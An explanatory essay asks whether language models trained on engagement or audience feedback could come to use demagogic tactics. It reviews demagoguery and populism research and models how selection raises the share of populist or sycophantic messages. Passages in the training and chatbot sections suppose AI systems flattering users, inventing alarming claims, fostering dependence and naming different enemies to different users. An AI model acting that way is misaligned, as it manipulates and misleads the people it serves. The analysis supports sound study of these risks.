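# Could AI systems optimized for engagement reproduce the persuasive tactics of demagogic leaders?

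## What demagogic persuasion and engagement optimization are

A demagogue is a political leader who wins a following by setting a virtuous people against an enemy, blaming that enemy for the people's troubles, exaggerating dangers, lying for effect, or claiming that only they can put things right. Engagement is measured user behaviour, such as clicks, likes, shares, replies, session length and return visits. Engagement optimization means adjusting a system to raise those measurements. A social media company does this when it reorders a feed to keep people scrolling. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and a company could optimize that model for engagement by training it on the conversations that users prolonged.

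### The demagogue

In Athens in the fifth century BC, *dēmagōgós* was a neutral word for a leader of the people, and, as Ballacci recounts in *Ancient Demagoguery and Contemporary Populism* (2025), Athenians could use it of Pericles as readily as of Cleon. Plato and Aristotle did much to give it its bad sense. In the *Gorgias*, Plato's Socrates describes orators who are expert at guessing what citizens want to hear and flattering them with it, but who have no idea what would do them good. Cleon became this tradition's standard example of a demagogue, portrayed as both manipulating the people and being their slave. In Aristotle's account, demagogues flourish where rich and poor have drawn apart and the middle class has shrunk, and they gain power by widening the split. He accepted emotional appeals that bore on the subject of a speech, but associated demagogues with appeals unconnected to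 it, which is close to what researchers now call manipulation.

In Ballacci's summary of the ancient view, demagoguery is a corrupted form of popular rule in which unprincipled leaders inflame divisions between factions until popular power turns into tyranny. This definition is reasonable for a historian, but much of it concerns the leader's character and the fate of the regime, which a transcript doesn't show. Scholars of rhetoric have tried to define demagogic speech instead. *Democracy, Demagoguery, and Critical Rhetoric* (2005), by Patricia Roberts-Miller, describes demagoguery as "polarizing propaganda that motivates members of an ingroup to hate and scapegoat" some out-group, largely by promising certainty and stability. In *Characteristics of Demagoguery* (2012), Roberts-Miller adds that it need not be emotional. Madison Grant's racist tract *The Passing of the Great Race* is full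 of data and analysis, so an automated detector that counted angry words would miss it.

*Prophets of Deceit* (Lowenthal and Guterman, 1949) is still the most detailed catalogue of the techniques. It covers the speeches and periodicals of pro-fascist and antisemitic agitators in the United States, such as Gerald L. K. Smith, and sorts the material under four headings: discontent, the opponent, the movement and the leader. Any advocate of social change has something to say under each heading. A reformer names a grievance, identifies who or what sustains it, organizes people to remove it and offers to lead them. An agitator treats the same four themes differently, as an incident in the book shows. On a crowded New York bus, a woman complains that other passengers are squeezing her and that something should be done. One passenger answers that the company should put more buses on the route. Another,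 the agitator, says that the company has nothing to do with it, that the trouble is all those foreigners, and that they should go back where they came from. Both respond to the same discomfort, but the agitator blames a group of people instead of the shortage of buses.

In Lowenthal and Guterman's account, the agitator cares little about the discontent itself. Agitators complained about unemployment when the public worried about it, then joined the complaints about waste when the government set up public works to relieve it. The agitator follows his audience's resentments and amplifies them, and he boasts of saying aloud what his listeners already think. The movement he offers is vague and open to nearly everyone outside the small group he brands as enemies. He bases his claim to lead it more on his suffering than on his understanding. He presents himself both as a "great little man", with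 a bad tooth and unpaid taxes like anybody else, and as a "bullet-proof martyr" whose enemies are always about to murder him. One agitator reported threats to his life from October 1936 until April 1948 but was never assaulted during that time.

*Prophets of Deceit* studies the agitators' texts. It presents its claims about how audiences might react as hypotheses and has no data on how they did react. It looks for what the agitators had in common, mostly sets aside their differences, and does not code a comparison set of speeches by ordinary politicians. In his introduction, the sociologist Max Horkheimer conceded that the agitators had never built a unified organization, even at their peak. The book is therefore good evidence of what demagogic speech contains, but not that it works.

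### Parts that can be measured

For measurement it helps to take demagogy apart. Five components cover most of what the theorists describe:

- People against elite. The speaker divides society into good ordinary people and a corrupt few who rule them.
- Hostility to out-groups. The speaker blames a minority, foreigners or political opponents for the audience's problems, or describes them as vermin, criminals or traitors.
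- Exaggerated threat. The speaker presents a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence allows.
- Falsehood. The speaker makes checkable claims that are untrue.
- The leader as sole remedy. The speaker offers a person, in place of a policy or an institution, as the solution.

Some of these components are harder to score than others. A careful reader can identify the division of society, the hostility and the self-promotion from the text alone. Judging exaggeration and falsehood also requires knowing the facts, so a coder has to know whether crime is rising before deciding that a speech about a crime wave is alarmist. The components also don't always occur together. For example, a politician may attack a corrupt elite without saying anything inaccurate, or lie without targeting minorities.

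Demagogues and ordinary politicians also use identity appeals and leader cues. In an identity appeal, a speaker asks people to judge an issue as members of a group, such as farmers, Catholics or parents. The appeal becomes demagogic only when the speaker sets the group against an enemy. A leader cue (political scientists often write "elite cue") is the information that a known politician or party holds a position. Supporters may then adopt the position without hearing any argument for it. A demagogue with a large following can use leader cues heavily. A chatbot has no followers in that sense, but it can report what a politician thinks, and users may come to treat the chatbot itself as an authority.

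### Why researchers measure populism instead

Most of the quantitative work concerns populism, which overlaps with the first component on the list. General usage has also shifted toward *populist*. The American Scholar's *A Vacuum at the Center* cites counts showing that *demagogue* was the more common word in English-language books from 1800 to 1970, after which *populist* surged to a lead of roughly nine to one. *Populist* sounds less like an accusation, and researchers can apply its definition without judging anybody's motives.

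That definition comes from the political scientists Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser, in *Populism*. They treat populism as a "thin-centered ideology" that splits society into two homogeneous and hostile camps, "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite", and holds that politics should express the general will of the people. Because the division is moral, a populist can keep attacking the elite after becoming president. Hugo Chávez, for example, could say as president of Venezuela that real power lay with shadowy forces elsewhere. The ideology is thin because it gives no guidance on taxes, schools or borders, so populists combine it with a fuller programme, the host ideology. Alberto Fujimori joined populism to free-market economics in Peru in the 1990s, and Chávez joined it to radical socialism a decade later. In Europe the host is often nativism, the view that a state belongs to its native group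 and that outsiders threaten it. Nativism is directed at outsiders rather than the elite, but it occurs with populism so often that many people confuse the two. As van Kessel argues in *Not everyone can be a populist*, they are different concepts.

Thin populism, the bare claim about the people and the elite, therefore involves much less than demagogy. Its definition does not include scapegoating minorities, exaggerating or lying. Demagogy can also occur without populism, since Roberts-Miller finds that elites quite often direct it at other elites. *Populism vs. Demagogism* (2021) goes further and defines the two as opposites, with populism rising from below and demagogy imposed from above. Few researchers distinguish the two that sharply, but a finding about whether populist messages persuade still covers only one of demagogy's five components.

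Researchers have scored populism in speeches in several ways. The easiest is the dictionary method, in which a computer counts words from a list of telltale terms. Its weakness is that all politicians, populist or not, talk about "the people". Specialists treat holistic grading as the benchmark. In this method, trained coders read a whole speech and give it a single score from 0 (little or no populism) through 1 (clear populism, used inconsistently or mildly) to 2 (strong populism throughout). *Populism Meets AI* (Jung, Chatterley and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rubric. Coders look for a world split into good and evil, issues inflated to cosmic proportions, a virtuous people, an elite that conspires against it, a demand for systemic change, and a readiness to use any means. They calibrate their grading on sample speeches with agreed scores, from Tony Blair at 0.0 and Barack Obama at 0.3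 to Sarah Palin at 1.5 and Evo Morales at 2.0.

Human coders are slow and must know the language of each speech, so Jung and colleagues gave the same training materials to language models. The models scored twelve speeches from the United Kingdom, Turkey and Montenegro, five times each. OpenAI's GPT-5, in its slower reasoning mode, differed from the human average by 0.15 on the two-point scale, Alibaba's openly available Qwen3 by 0.13, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, the weakest model tested, by 0.41. These are good results for the leading models of 2025, but twelve speeches is a small set, and most of the British and Montenegrin ones score near zero, so the agreement depends heavily on a few Turkish speeches. Most models also scored the least populist speeches a little too high and the most populist too low. A researcher who used such a model to track whether a chatbot was becoming more populist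 would probably underestimate the change.

### How feedback changes a language model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. The model can then continue almost any document, including a demagogue's speech, but has no particular tendency to be helpful. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller body of material chosen to shape its behaviour.

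Some of that material is feedback. In the usual arrangement people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a number r. The standard formula turns the difference between two numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two rewards are equal, the prediction is 50%. If A's reward is one unit higher, it is about 73%. The developer then lets the language model write many answers and adjusts it so that answers with high rewards become more likely. To stop it from sliding into gibberish that happens to score well, the developer usually subtracts a penalty, so that the quantity to maximize is

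average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where β sets how tightly the model must stay near its earlier behaviour. A simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, dispenses with the reward formula: the model writes several messages, an audience picks its favourite, and the developer trains the model to imitate the winner.

Neither procedure specifies tactics. The model learns to write clearly if raters reward clarity, and to agree with them if they reward agreement. Agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy. It resembles the flattery Plato complained of, but it is not yet demagogy, because a sycophantic chatbot can agree with a socialist in one conversation and a nationalist in the next, and it doesn't need to invoke an enemy to do so. Whether feedback also favours invoking enemies and raising alarm depends on what the audience rewards and what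 the developer counts as a reward.

### Four targets

"What the audience likes" can mean at least four things. Engagement is behaviour on the platform. Immediate approval is a judgement of the message itself, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Persuasion on an issue is a change in what people believe or favour, which researchers can establish only by asking people who saw the message about the issue and comparing their answers with those of people who did not. Votes involve both the decision to turn out and the choice between candidates.

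A message can raise engagement, approval or persuasion while lowering another of the three or leaving it unchanged. An insulting post may draw hundreds of replies from people who detest it, so engagement rises while approval falls. A chatbot that correctly answers a question about voter registration in one line will please the user and end the session. Flattery that affirms an opinion the user already holds may earn a high rating without changing that opinion.

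Persuading people is also different from getting them to vote. *What is populism actually good for* (Kustov and Dai, 2026) reports that populist rhetoric had no meaningful persuasive effect, but that abstention was about 1.5 percentage points lower in contests with at least one populist candidate. The effect was concentrated among voters who already held populist attitudes and liked the candidate's policies. On these numbers, such rhetoric would be of some use to a system trained to get supporters to the polls but of little use to one trained to change minds.

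### How researchers report effects

An effect is a difference between people who saw a message and comparable people who did not. Studies report that difference in units that are easy to confuse.

Percentage points measure the change in a share. If 30% of voters abstain when no populist candidate runs and 28.5% abstain when one does, abstention has fallen by 1.5 percentage points, which is a relative fall of 5% because 1.5 is a twentieth of 30. Relative figures sound more impressive when the starting share is small. For example, a rise from 1% to 2% doubles the share by adding one person in every hundred.

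Persuasion studies often ask people to rate their agreement with a statement, or their support for a candidate, from 0 to 100. An average shift of 3 points on that scale could mean that everybody moved by 3 points or that one person in ten moved by 30. It does not mean that 3% of people changed their minds, and it does not show how many people crossed the midpoint, which is closer to what matters in an election.

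Odds ratios are the least intuitive. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 50% chance has odds of 1. Multiplying the odds by 1.5, which is what an odds ratio of 1.5 means, raises a 50% chance to 60% and a 2% chance to just under 3%. Studies of sharing on social media, where most posts get few shares, can therefore report large ratios for small absolute changes.

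### Three questions

Whether an AI system optimized for engagement could reproduce a demagogue's tactics breaks into three questions that need different evidence.

Selection is the question of whether training a model on an audience's responses makes it use the tactics more often. Answering this question requires comparing the same model's messages before and after that training, scoring them for the components listed above.

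Effect means whether the tactics persuade people when a model uses them. Only experiments on people can measure this, and the results may differ for each of the four targets. Training could select a tactic that persuades nobody, for instance because it pleases raters who already agree with it, or because it works on the simulated voters used in training but not on real ones.

The question of deployment is whether companies optimize their commercial chatbots in this way, which concerns business practice as much as machine learning. A laboratory can show that a training method produces scapegoating, but the finding applies to a product on the market only if the company uses a similar method and reward, and its other safeguards don't stop the result.

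## Why optimizing for an audience's response could select demagogic tactics

Training a model on an audience's response can make a tactic more common without the developer intending or noticing it. If the model's messages succeed more often when they attack an enemy, training will make it attack enemies more often, even if it has no political aims.

### Keeping the winner of each pair

Rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the messages its audience preferred, is the easiest method to analyze. Suppose a share p of a model's campaign messages is populist and the rest are plain. The audience compares the messages in random pairs and prefers a populist message to a plain one with probability s.

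In a share p² of the pairs both messages are populist, so the winner must be populist too. Another 2p(1 − p) of the pairs are mixed, and a populist message wins a fraction s of those. If the retrained model reproduces the mix of winners exactly, its new populist share p′ is

p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p)s = p + 2p(1 − p)(s − ½)

A realistic starting value for p is 27%. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a language model flagged 26.7% of the campaign messages written by Alibaba's Qwen3-8B as containing populist rhetoric. That share rose after El and Zou trained Qwen on a simulated audience's choices.

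With s at 55%, the populist share rises from 27% to 29.0% after one round and, if s stays the same, to about 50% after ten. With s at 45%, it falls to 25.0% after one round and about 12% after ten. The procedure is the same in both cases, so the direction depends on the audience's taste. With s at 50%, the share changes only by chance. For thin populism on its own, s may be close to 50%, since *The (in)effectiveness of populist rhetoric* (Dai and Kustov, 2023) found that such populism made no difference to which hypothetical candidate American survey respondents chose.

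The ten-round figures depend on the audience's taste staying fixed, which is doubtful. Voters might tire of hearing about the corrupt elite, or come to expect it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses what happens when users' preferences change as developers retrain the models, and shows that these changes in preference alter where the process settles.

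### The covariance rule

The pairs are a special case of a rule that George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the same rule for language models:

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z)

Here z is the amount of the trait in a message, for instance 1 if it is populist and 0 if it is plain. The relative success w is the probability that the model writes that message after a round of training, divided by the probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is the average of w × z minus the product of their separate averages. It is positive when messages with more of the trait than average tend to gain probability. In the example with s at 55%, w is 1.073 for populist messages and 0.973 for plain ones. The covariance is 0.27 × 0.73 × (1.073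 − 0.973), or about 0.02, which is the two-point rise from 27% to 29%.

The rule holds for any training method, as long as a message's score doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote it. It accounts for a change between two versions of a model but, as Soubki and colleagues point out, can't forecast the rest of a training run.

Selection can also strengthen a trait that isn't itself rewarded, if that trait tends to accompany one that is. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Soubki and colleagues found a similar effect in a small language model. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic, put a suggested answer in each question, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, five of the nine training runs produced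 a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. When the suggestions were right a quarter of the time or less, they had almost no influence by the end. The reward did not depend on whether the model agreed with the suggestion, but agreeing had correlated with being correct.

Demagogic tactics could spread in the same way. An audience may like short, confident and concrete messages. If the model's populist messages happen to be shorter and more concrete than its non-populist ones, its messages will become more populist even though the audience doesn't care about populism. A developer could test for this by having the model write non-populist messages in the same vivid style and checking whether the audience still prefers the populist ones.

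### How far training can push

When a developer uses a reward model instead of picking winners, a second formula gives the result. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best solution to the usual training problem, average reward minus a penalty for distance from the starting model, is

new probability of x = old probability of x × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

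where x is a message, r(x) is its reward, exp is the exponential function, and β is the weight on the penalty. Z is the number that makes all the new probabilities add up to one. The formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of correctness, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes.

Under the standard preference formula, a 55% chance of winning corresponds to a reward advantage of about 0.2. Suppose every populist message has that advantage over every plain one. Training then raises the share of populist messages from 27% to 31% if the penalty weight β is 1, or to 73% if β is 0.1. Without the penalty, the optimal model produces only the highest-scoring text.

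Repeated selection and a weak penalty are closely related. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers keep retraining a model on the outputs that users pick, such as one of four pictures from an image generator. If users choose from very large batches, t rounds have the same effect as a single optimization with β equal to 1/t. Ten such rounds would therefore take the populist share to 73%, compared with 50% if users chose between only two outputs in each round, because they would have less to choose from. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that only the highest-reward outputs remain at the end of the process, unless the developer mixes some of the original data back in at every round.

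### Why engagement and votes can disagree

So far "success" has meant winning a comparison. Engagement adds up responses instead, and the same audience can then push the model the other way. Suppose that 30% of an audience enjoys populist messages and the other 70% mildly dislikes them:

| | Share of audience | Engage with a plain message | Engage with a populist message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 30% | 10% | 20% |
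| Everyone else | 70% | 5% | 4% |
| Whole audience | 100% | 6.5% | 8.8% |

The populist message gets about a third more engagement than the plain one, even though most people respond to it less. If the developer trains on messages in proportion to the engagement they received, the populist share rises from 27% to 33%. Suppose instead that the developer shows people pairs of messages, has them vote for the one they are more likely to engage with, and trains on the winners. If one randomly chosen person judges each pair, the populist message wins 30% of the pairs that contain one message of each kind, and the populist share falls to 19%. If the whole audience decides by majority, the plain message wins all of those pairs and the populist share falls to 7%.

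Optimizing for engagement can favor demagogic tactics because engagement measures how intensely people respond but subtracts nothing for those a message repels. They count as zero, the same as people who never noticed it, so a message that excites a few people can score well even if it alienates many. How often this happens is an empirical question. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) concludes from a mathematical model that engagement is a good proxy for what benefits users on some platforms and a poor one on others, depending on the content available.

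### What has to be true

The argument holds only if demagogic tactics raise whatever the developer measures. Reward models for chatbots do sometimes favour sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, had models write answers that endorsed a user's mistake and answers that corrected it, then scored both with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, the endorsements scored higher on average. When they generated several answers to each of those questions and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased with the number of answers. On the remaining questions, the same procedure reduced it. This is good evidence that the reward determines whether optimization increases or reduces sycophancy, but the result may not extend to scapegoating, which people may like less than flattery.

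The model also has to produce the tactic already, because selection only changes how often existing kinds of message appear. The factor p(1 − p) in the formula makes selection slow when a tactic is rare. A tactic that starts at 1% and wins 55% of its contests needs nearly 40 rounds to reach 27%. A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, but a developer who samples a few thousand messages will probably never see a tactic that occurs once in a million. Populist phrasing is easily common enough to be selected, but open scapegoating of a minority may not be if earlier safety training has made it very rare.

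Lastly, selection for the tactic requires that no other part of the training cancel its advantage. A developer can try to cancel it by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every message that shows the tactic. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops a trait from increasing, which for a uniform advantage of 0.2 is 0.2. Applying the penalty is harder, because the developer needs a detector that recognizes the tactic. Training will favour any version of the tactic that the detector misses, and a calm, statistical case against an out-group is easy to miss. Companies can also refuse to allow such training, as OpenAI's fine-tuning service did when it rejected El and Zou's attempt to train one of its models on election messages.

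### What a chatbot lacks

Unlike a demagogue, a chatbot has no reputation, leads no movement, and doesn't belong to the group it might claim to defend. Users have little reason to feel included when it says "us", and it can't run for office. These differences are a serious objection to the idea that a chatbot would copy all of a demagogue's tactics, but the objection is weaker when a model writes speeches or posts for a politician, who has the identity and following that the model lacks.

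Concern for reputation can both encourage and restrain a politician's use of demagogic tactics. *Multidimensional Signaling and the Rise of Cultural Politics* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models campaign rhetoric as a signal of what a politician wants, which less popular politicians use to pass for more popular ones. If that is why anti-elite talk attracts voters, a chatbot gains little from it, because it will never govern. But a politician who blames bankers in one town and immigrants in the next risks exposure, while a chatbot talks to each user privately and could name a different enemy every time. It could probably come closest to presenting itself as the only remedy by encouraging users to rely on it over friends or experts, which would raise return visits.

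Another objection is that companies reward trust and accuracy as well as engagement. The formula adds these rewards together, so if engagement gives populist messages an advantage of 0.2 and accuracy ratings give plain messages an advantage of 0.3, populism declines. As El and Zou acknowledge, real users may also punish invented claims, because they know things that a simulated audience doesn't. The objection holds for a company that measures accuracy well and gives it enough weight. But engagement is easier to measure, and *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) notes that a few chatbot platforms are publicly known to optimize for forms of user feedback.

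### Races to the bottom

Competition can change how much a company values accuracy. Suppose two companies offer similar chatbots, and alarming messages bring users back more often. If one company adopts them, it takes users from the other. If both do, neither gains an advantage, but a company that stops will lose users. El and Zou argue that the incentive to hold back is weak because the public bears most of the harm.

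Bernhardt, Krasa and Shadmehr's *Demagogues and the Economic Fragility of Democracies* (2022) describes the same trap among politicians. In its model, some politicians guard voters' long-run interests while demagogues offer voters more to consume now. Poorer voters find the demagogues' offer attractive, so the farsighted politicians have to imitate it to win, and the lost investment can eventually destroy the democracy. These demagogues compete on spending policy and need no scapegoats, so the model supports the claim that competition pushes politicians to copy demagogues more than it supports any claim about rhetoric.

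*Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who can attract engagement either by improving their work or by using tricks such as misleading headlines, which take less effort. A platform that ranks by engagement rewards both, and once creators have adapted, it can end up with worse results than a platform that ranks directly by quality. A language model needs no more computation to invent an alarming claim than to write a true one, while checking facts takes extra work.

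Each of these races depends on an audience that rewards the tactic. If users left chatbots that alarmed them, competition would push companies to avoid alarming them.

### Populism as a gamble

*When Do Politicians Use Populist Rhetoric?* (Dai and Kustov, 2021) argues that populism is a risky way to win votes and appeals mainly to candidates who are behind. This would explain why many politicians don't use it.

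In Dai and Kustov's model, each of two candidates divides a fixed amount of effort between conventional and populist campaigning. Conventional campaigning attracts undecided voters, with diminishing returns. Populist campaigning drives away the opponent's supporters but also some of the candidate's own. Suppose one candidate has 40% support and the other 45%, and populism repels the opponent's supporters at 1.2 times the rate at which it repels the candidate's own. If the trailing candidate shifts 1% of the campaign's effort into populism, the leader loses 0.54 percentage points and the trailing candidate loses 0.40, a net gain of 0.14. If the leader makes the same shift, the trailing candidate loses 0.48 and the leader loses 0.45, a net gain of 0.03. Either candidate would also give up some undecided voters, so the leader has much less reason to make the shift. The trailing candidate benefits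 more because they have fewer supporters to lose and more opposing supporters to drive away. This basic version of the model has no randomness, but Dai and Kustov state that the result also holds when candidates are uncertain how well populism works.

Dai and Kustov tested the prediction on 3,436 speeches by American presidential candidates from 1952 to 2016, using a classifier trained on hand-coded passages. Candidates who were behind in the latest poll used nearly twice as much populist rhetoric as candidates who were ahead. Their examples are Barry Goldwater, George McGovern and, in 2016, Donald Trump. The difference is small in absolute terms, about 1.2 percentage points of a speech's passages, because most speeches contain no populism. The large number of speeches also makes the result look more certain than it is. When they averaged each candidate's speeches by month, which left 189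 observations, the gap was about the same size but no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

Being out of power may matter more than being behind in the polls. In the same data, candidates of the party that held the White House used less populism by 2 to 3 points, a larger gap than the one for polling. Magdalena Breyer, in Populism Observer's *The strategic use of Populism* (2022), reports that parties are substantially more populist in opposition, but that mainstream parties don't really become more populist when they lose votes. Politicians also respond to local taste. Gennaro, Lecce and Morelli found that Republican candidates use more populist rhetoric in states where Trump is more popular, and Democratic candidates do the same where Bernie Sanders is more popular. This is roughly what the selection formula predicts when s differs from place to place, except that politicians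 can read the polls and adjust on purpose.

Optimization can favour risky messages too, for a different reason. Suppose that nine in ten populist messages fail, with a reward of −0.5, and one in ten succeeds, with a reward of 3, while every plain message gets 0. The average populist message then scores worse than a plain one. Under weak optimization, with β at 10, the populist share falls from 27% to 26.8%. With β at 1 it rises to 49%, because the exponential gives the rare successes much more weight. Shapira and colleagues identify the same effect for sycophancy, where a few very high-scoring answers can reverse the direction of the change. A trailing candidate who tries a populist speech on the electorate loses supporters if it fails, but a developer with a simulated audience can discard the nine failures before any voter sees them and train the model on the success.

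## Survey experiments on populist rhetoric, group identity and leaders' cues

Survey experiments can isolate the effect of populist rhetoric, which election results can't do because politicians who use it also differ from their rivals in their policies, parties and prospects. Researchers write two versions of a message that differ only in the tactic under study, and a computer randomly assigns each participant to see one of them. If the two groups' answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the tactic caused the difference. Political scientists have used this method to test populist wording, appeals to group identity and leaders' cues.

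### Populist wording and the choice of candidate

In April 2022, Dai and Kustov recruited 1,004 Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked them to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates for their own party's nomination to the House of Representatives. Each person made four choices. A computer randomly and independently selected each candidate's features, including job, political experience, positions on immigration and the economy, and the wording of the campaign message. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much one feature changes a candidate's chance of being chosen, averaged over all the other features.

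Dai and Kustov tested campaign messages that treated the people as a single body with one will, attacked the elite in moral terms, or took the opposite line on either point. They wrote four versions of each element, paraphrasing real campaigns, so that the result wouldn't depend on one phrase. No populist element made a detectable difference to a candidate's chance of being chosen, even among the 56% of respondents who held populist attitudes. By contrast, candidates were 7 to 8 percentage points more likely to be chosen when their position on immigration or the economy matched that of the respondent's party.

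Failing to detect an effect is weak evidence that there is none, especially with about a thousand respondents. Dai and Kustov therefore ran an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out any effect larger than a threshold they set at 4 percentage points. For each populist feature, the plausible range lay within that threshold. The effect of combining all the features is less certain. Dai and Kustov's coefficients show a gain of 2.0 points, with a standard error of 3.1, for a candidate who used every populist element but whose policies were out of line with the respondent's party. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 8.

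Kustov and Dai later repeated the test with 3,502 Americans who made eight choices each, which made small effects much easier to detect. Respondents chose populist candidates slightly more often, but the advantage was tiny compared with the effect of policy.

Populist wording can also hint at policy. A voter who reads an attack on out-of-touch elites may guess that the candidate is right-wing and react to that guess. *Can thin populism be manipulated without manipulating host ideology* reports three experiments in the United States and the United Kingdom that tested for this. The populist wordings conveyed the intended ideas, but some also changed how readers perceived the candidate's wider ideology. Some effects in this literature, in either direction, may therefore be reactions to an implied policy.

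### Twenty-two studies combined

*Populism and Vote Choice* is more favourable to the idea that populist appeals work. It is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the estimates of earlier ones, and it covers 22 studies in ten countries. On average, messages that combined people-centrism with attacks on the elite raised a candidate's support by 4 percentage points. The meta-analysis also pools studies of each component on its own:

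| Appeal | Number of estimates | Average effect on support | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both components together | 10 | +4 points | −1 | +31 |
| People-centrism (the people should rule) | 23 | +5 points | 0 | +24 |
| Anti-elitism (the elite is corrupt) | 19 | −1 point | −19 | +22 |

Only the first two averages are statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimates vary widely, and some of the highest deserve little weight. The 31-point estimate comes from a single American study, and the meta-analysis suggests that the study's sample size, or the cutoff that turned ratings into votes, may have inflated it. Some other high estimates come from a French survey of Yellow Vest protesters, who were not typical voters.

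This conflicts with Dai and Kustov's result less than it seems to, since a gain of 4 points is within the uncertainty of their estimate for the full combination. The difference between the components is more informative about demagogy. People-centrism wins votes, but ordinary democrats also say that the people should rule. One of the estimates in that row comes from pluralist messages, which Dai and Kustov wrote as the opposite of populism. Anti-elitism, which names an enemy, wins no votes on average. It did especially badly in Germany, where attacks on the economic elite lowered a candidate's support by 19 points in one experiment.

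An advantage of 4 points is small in a campaign, but it adds up when a model is repeatedly trained on the winning messages. If populist messages beat plain ones in 54% of contests, keeping the winner of each pair raises the populist share of the model's messages from 27% to about 45% in ten rounds. Given what these voters reward, though, training should mostly increase talk of the people's right to rule. Attacks on the elite would spread only if they tended to appear in the same messages, much as floppy ears appeared in Belyaev's foxes when he bred them for tameness.

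### Supporters and everyone else

A vote choice reflects both what people think of the issue and what they think of the speaker. In *Winning Votes and Changing Minds*, Kollberg, Lauderdale and Wratil (2025) measured the two separately. In March 2022 they surveyed 8,890 people in the United Kingdom. Each respondent gave an opinion on one of nine issues, which included foreign aid and an undersea electricity cable to Iceland, and then rated an invented candidate from a photograph and a short biography. The candidate then argued for or against the proposal in either plain or populist language. The populist versions appealed to the British people and attacked politicians and bureaucrats as useless or out of touch. Afterwards, respondents gave their opinion on the issue and rated the candidate again.

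On average, populist arguments changed opinions on the issues no more than plain ones did. But they were more persuasive than plain ones among people who had liked the candidate beforehand, and less persuasive among those who had not. This pattern did not depend on whether the issue was familiar, and no particular issue stood out as suited to populist arguments.

Candidates who made populist arguments were rated 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who made plain ones, a gap that would move a candidate from the 50th percentile of ratings to about the 48th. The drop came from respondents with weak populist attitudes. Those with strong populist attitudes neither penalized the candidates nor clearly rewarded them.

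This is the best experimental evidence that populist rhetoric works mainly on people who already support the speaker. Kollberg and colleagues randomized the arguments and the candidates' profiles, but they couldn't randomize which respondents liked which candidates. Respondents who gave high initial ratings may have differed in other ways, for instance by being easier to please. They were also weak supporters at most, since they had just encountered the candidate on a survey page with no party label. Kollberg and colleagues think the pattern could be stronger for real politicians with parties, which seems likely, but they didn't test it.

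An effect confined to supporters can still win an election if it gets them to vote. Most conjoint experiments can't detect this because they force respondents to pick a candidate. Kustov and Dai let respondents abstain, which they did in 16% of their choices. They found that abstention fell by about 1.5 points when a populist was running, a small effect compared with that of policy. Respondents were 27 points more likely to vote if at least one candidate shared their position.

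Kustov and Dai also expected populist rhetoric to discourage people without populist attitudes from voting, but found no sign of this. This doesn't contradict the British result, because someone can think less of a candidate for attacking elites and still vote. More surprisingly, an unplanned analysis showed that when neither candidate agreed with the respondent on policy, populist rhetoric from either of them increased voting, whatever the respondent's attitudes.

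Clicking "abstain" in a survey is much easier than staying at home or going to a polling station. People who said they had not voted in 2024 did abstain more often in Kustov and Dai's experiment, but the correlation was only 0.21. *Populist attitudes and political engagement* reports three experiments, with samples from two countries, in which triggering populist attitudes did not make people more likely to participate in politics or donate to a campaign. A small effect on turnout is plausible, but there is still little evidence for it.

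### Blaming an enemy

Psychologists who study social identity observe that people want to think well of the groups they belong to. A speaker can use this by describing the audience as a deserving group under threat and blaming somebody outside it. Members can then keep their good opinion of the group, and they have a reason to act together. On this theory, populism is an identity appeal, and naming more enemies should make the appeal stronger.

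Researchers tested this prediction in an experiment in 15 countries in early 2017. Participants read a short news item in which an invented foundation warned that people's purchasing power would fall. One version gave only the facts. The others described the country's hardworking citizens as victims and blamed politicians, immigrants or both. Hameleers, Schmuck and colleagues (2021), members of the research network behind the project, found that messages stressing the importance of ordinary people activated every kind of populist attitude they measured.

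The effects on persuasion were smaller and less uniform. The item's message was that the economy would decline and policy had to change. Blaming politicians increased agreement with this message by 0.08 points on a seven-point scale, while blaming immigrants reduced it by 0.12 points. Blaming immigrants also reduced people's willingness to share the article, discuss it with a friend or sign a petition, by 0.23 points on another seven-point scale. Blaming both groups had no additional effect.

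The reaction also depended on how deprived people felt. Blaming politicians increased willingness to act only in the quarter of participants who believed most strongly that others always got more than they did. Blaming immigrants had no detectable effect on the fifth who felt most deprived, but it made nearly everyone else less willing to act.

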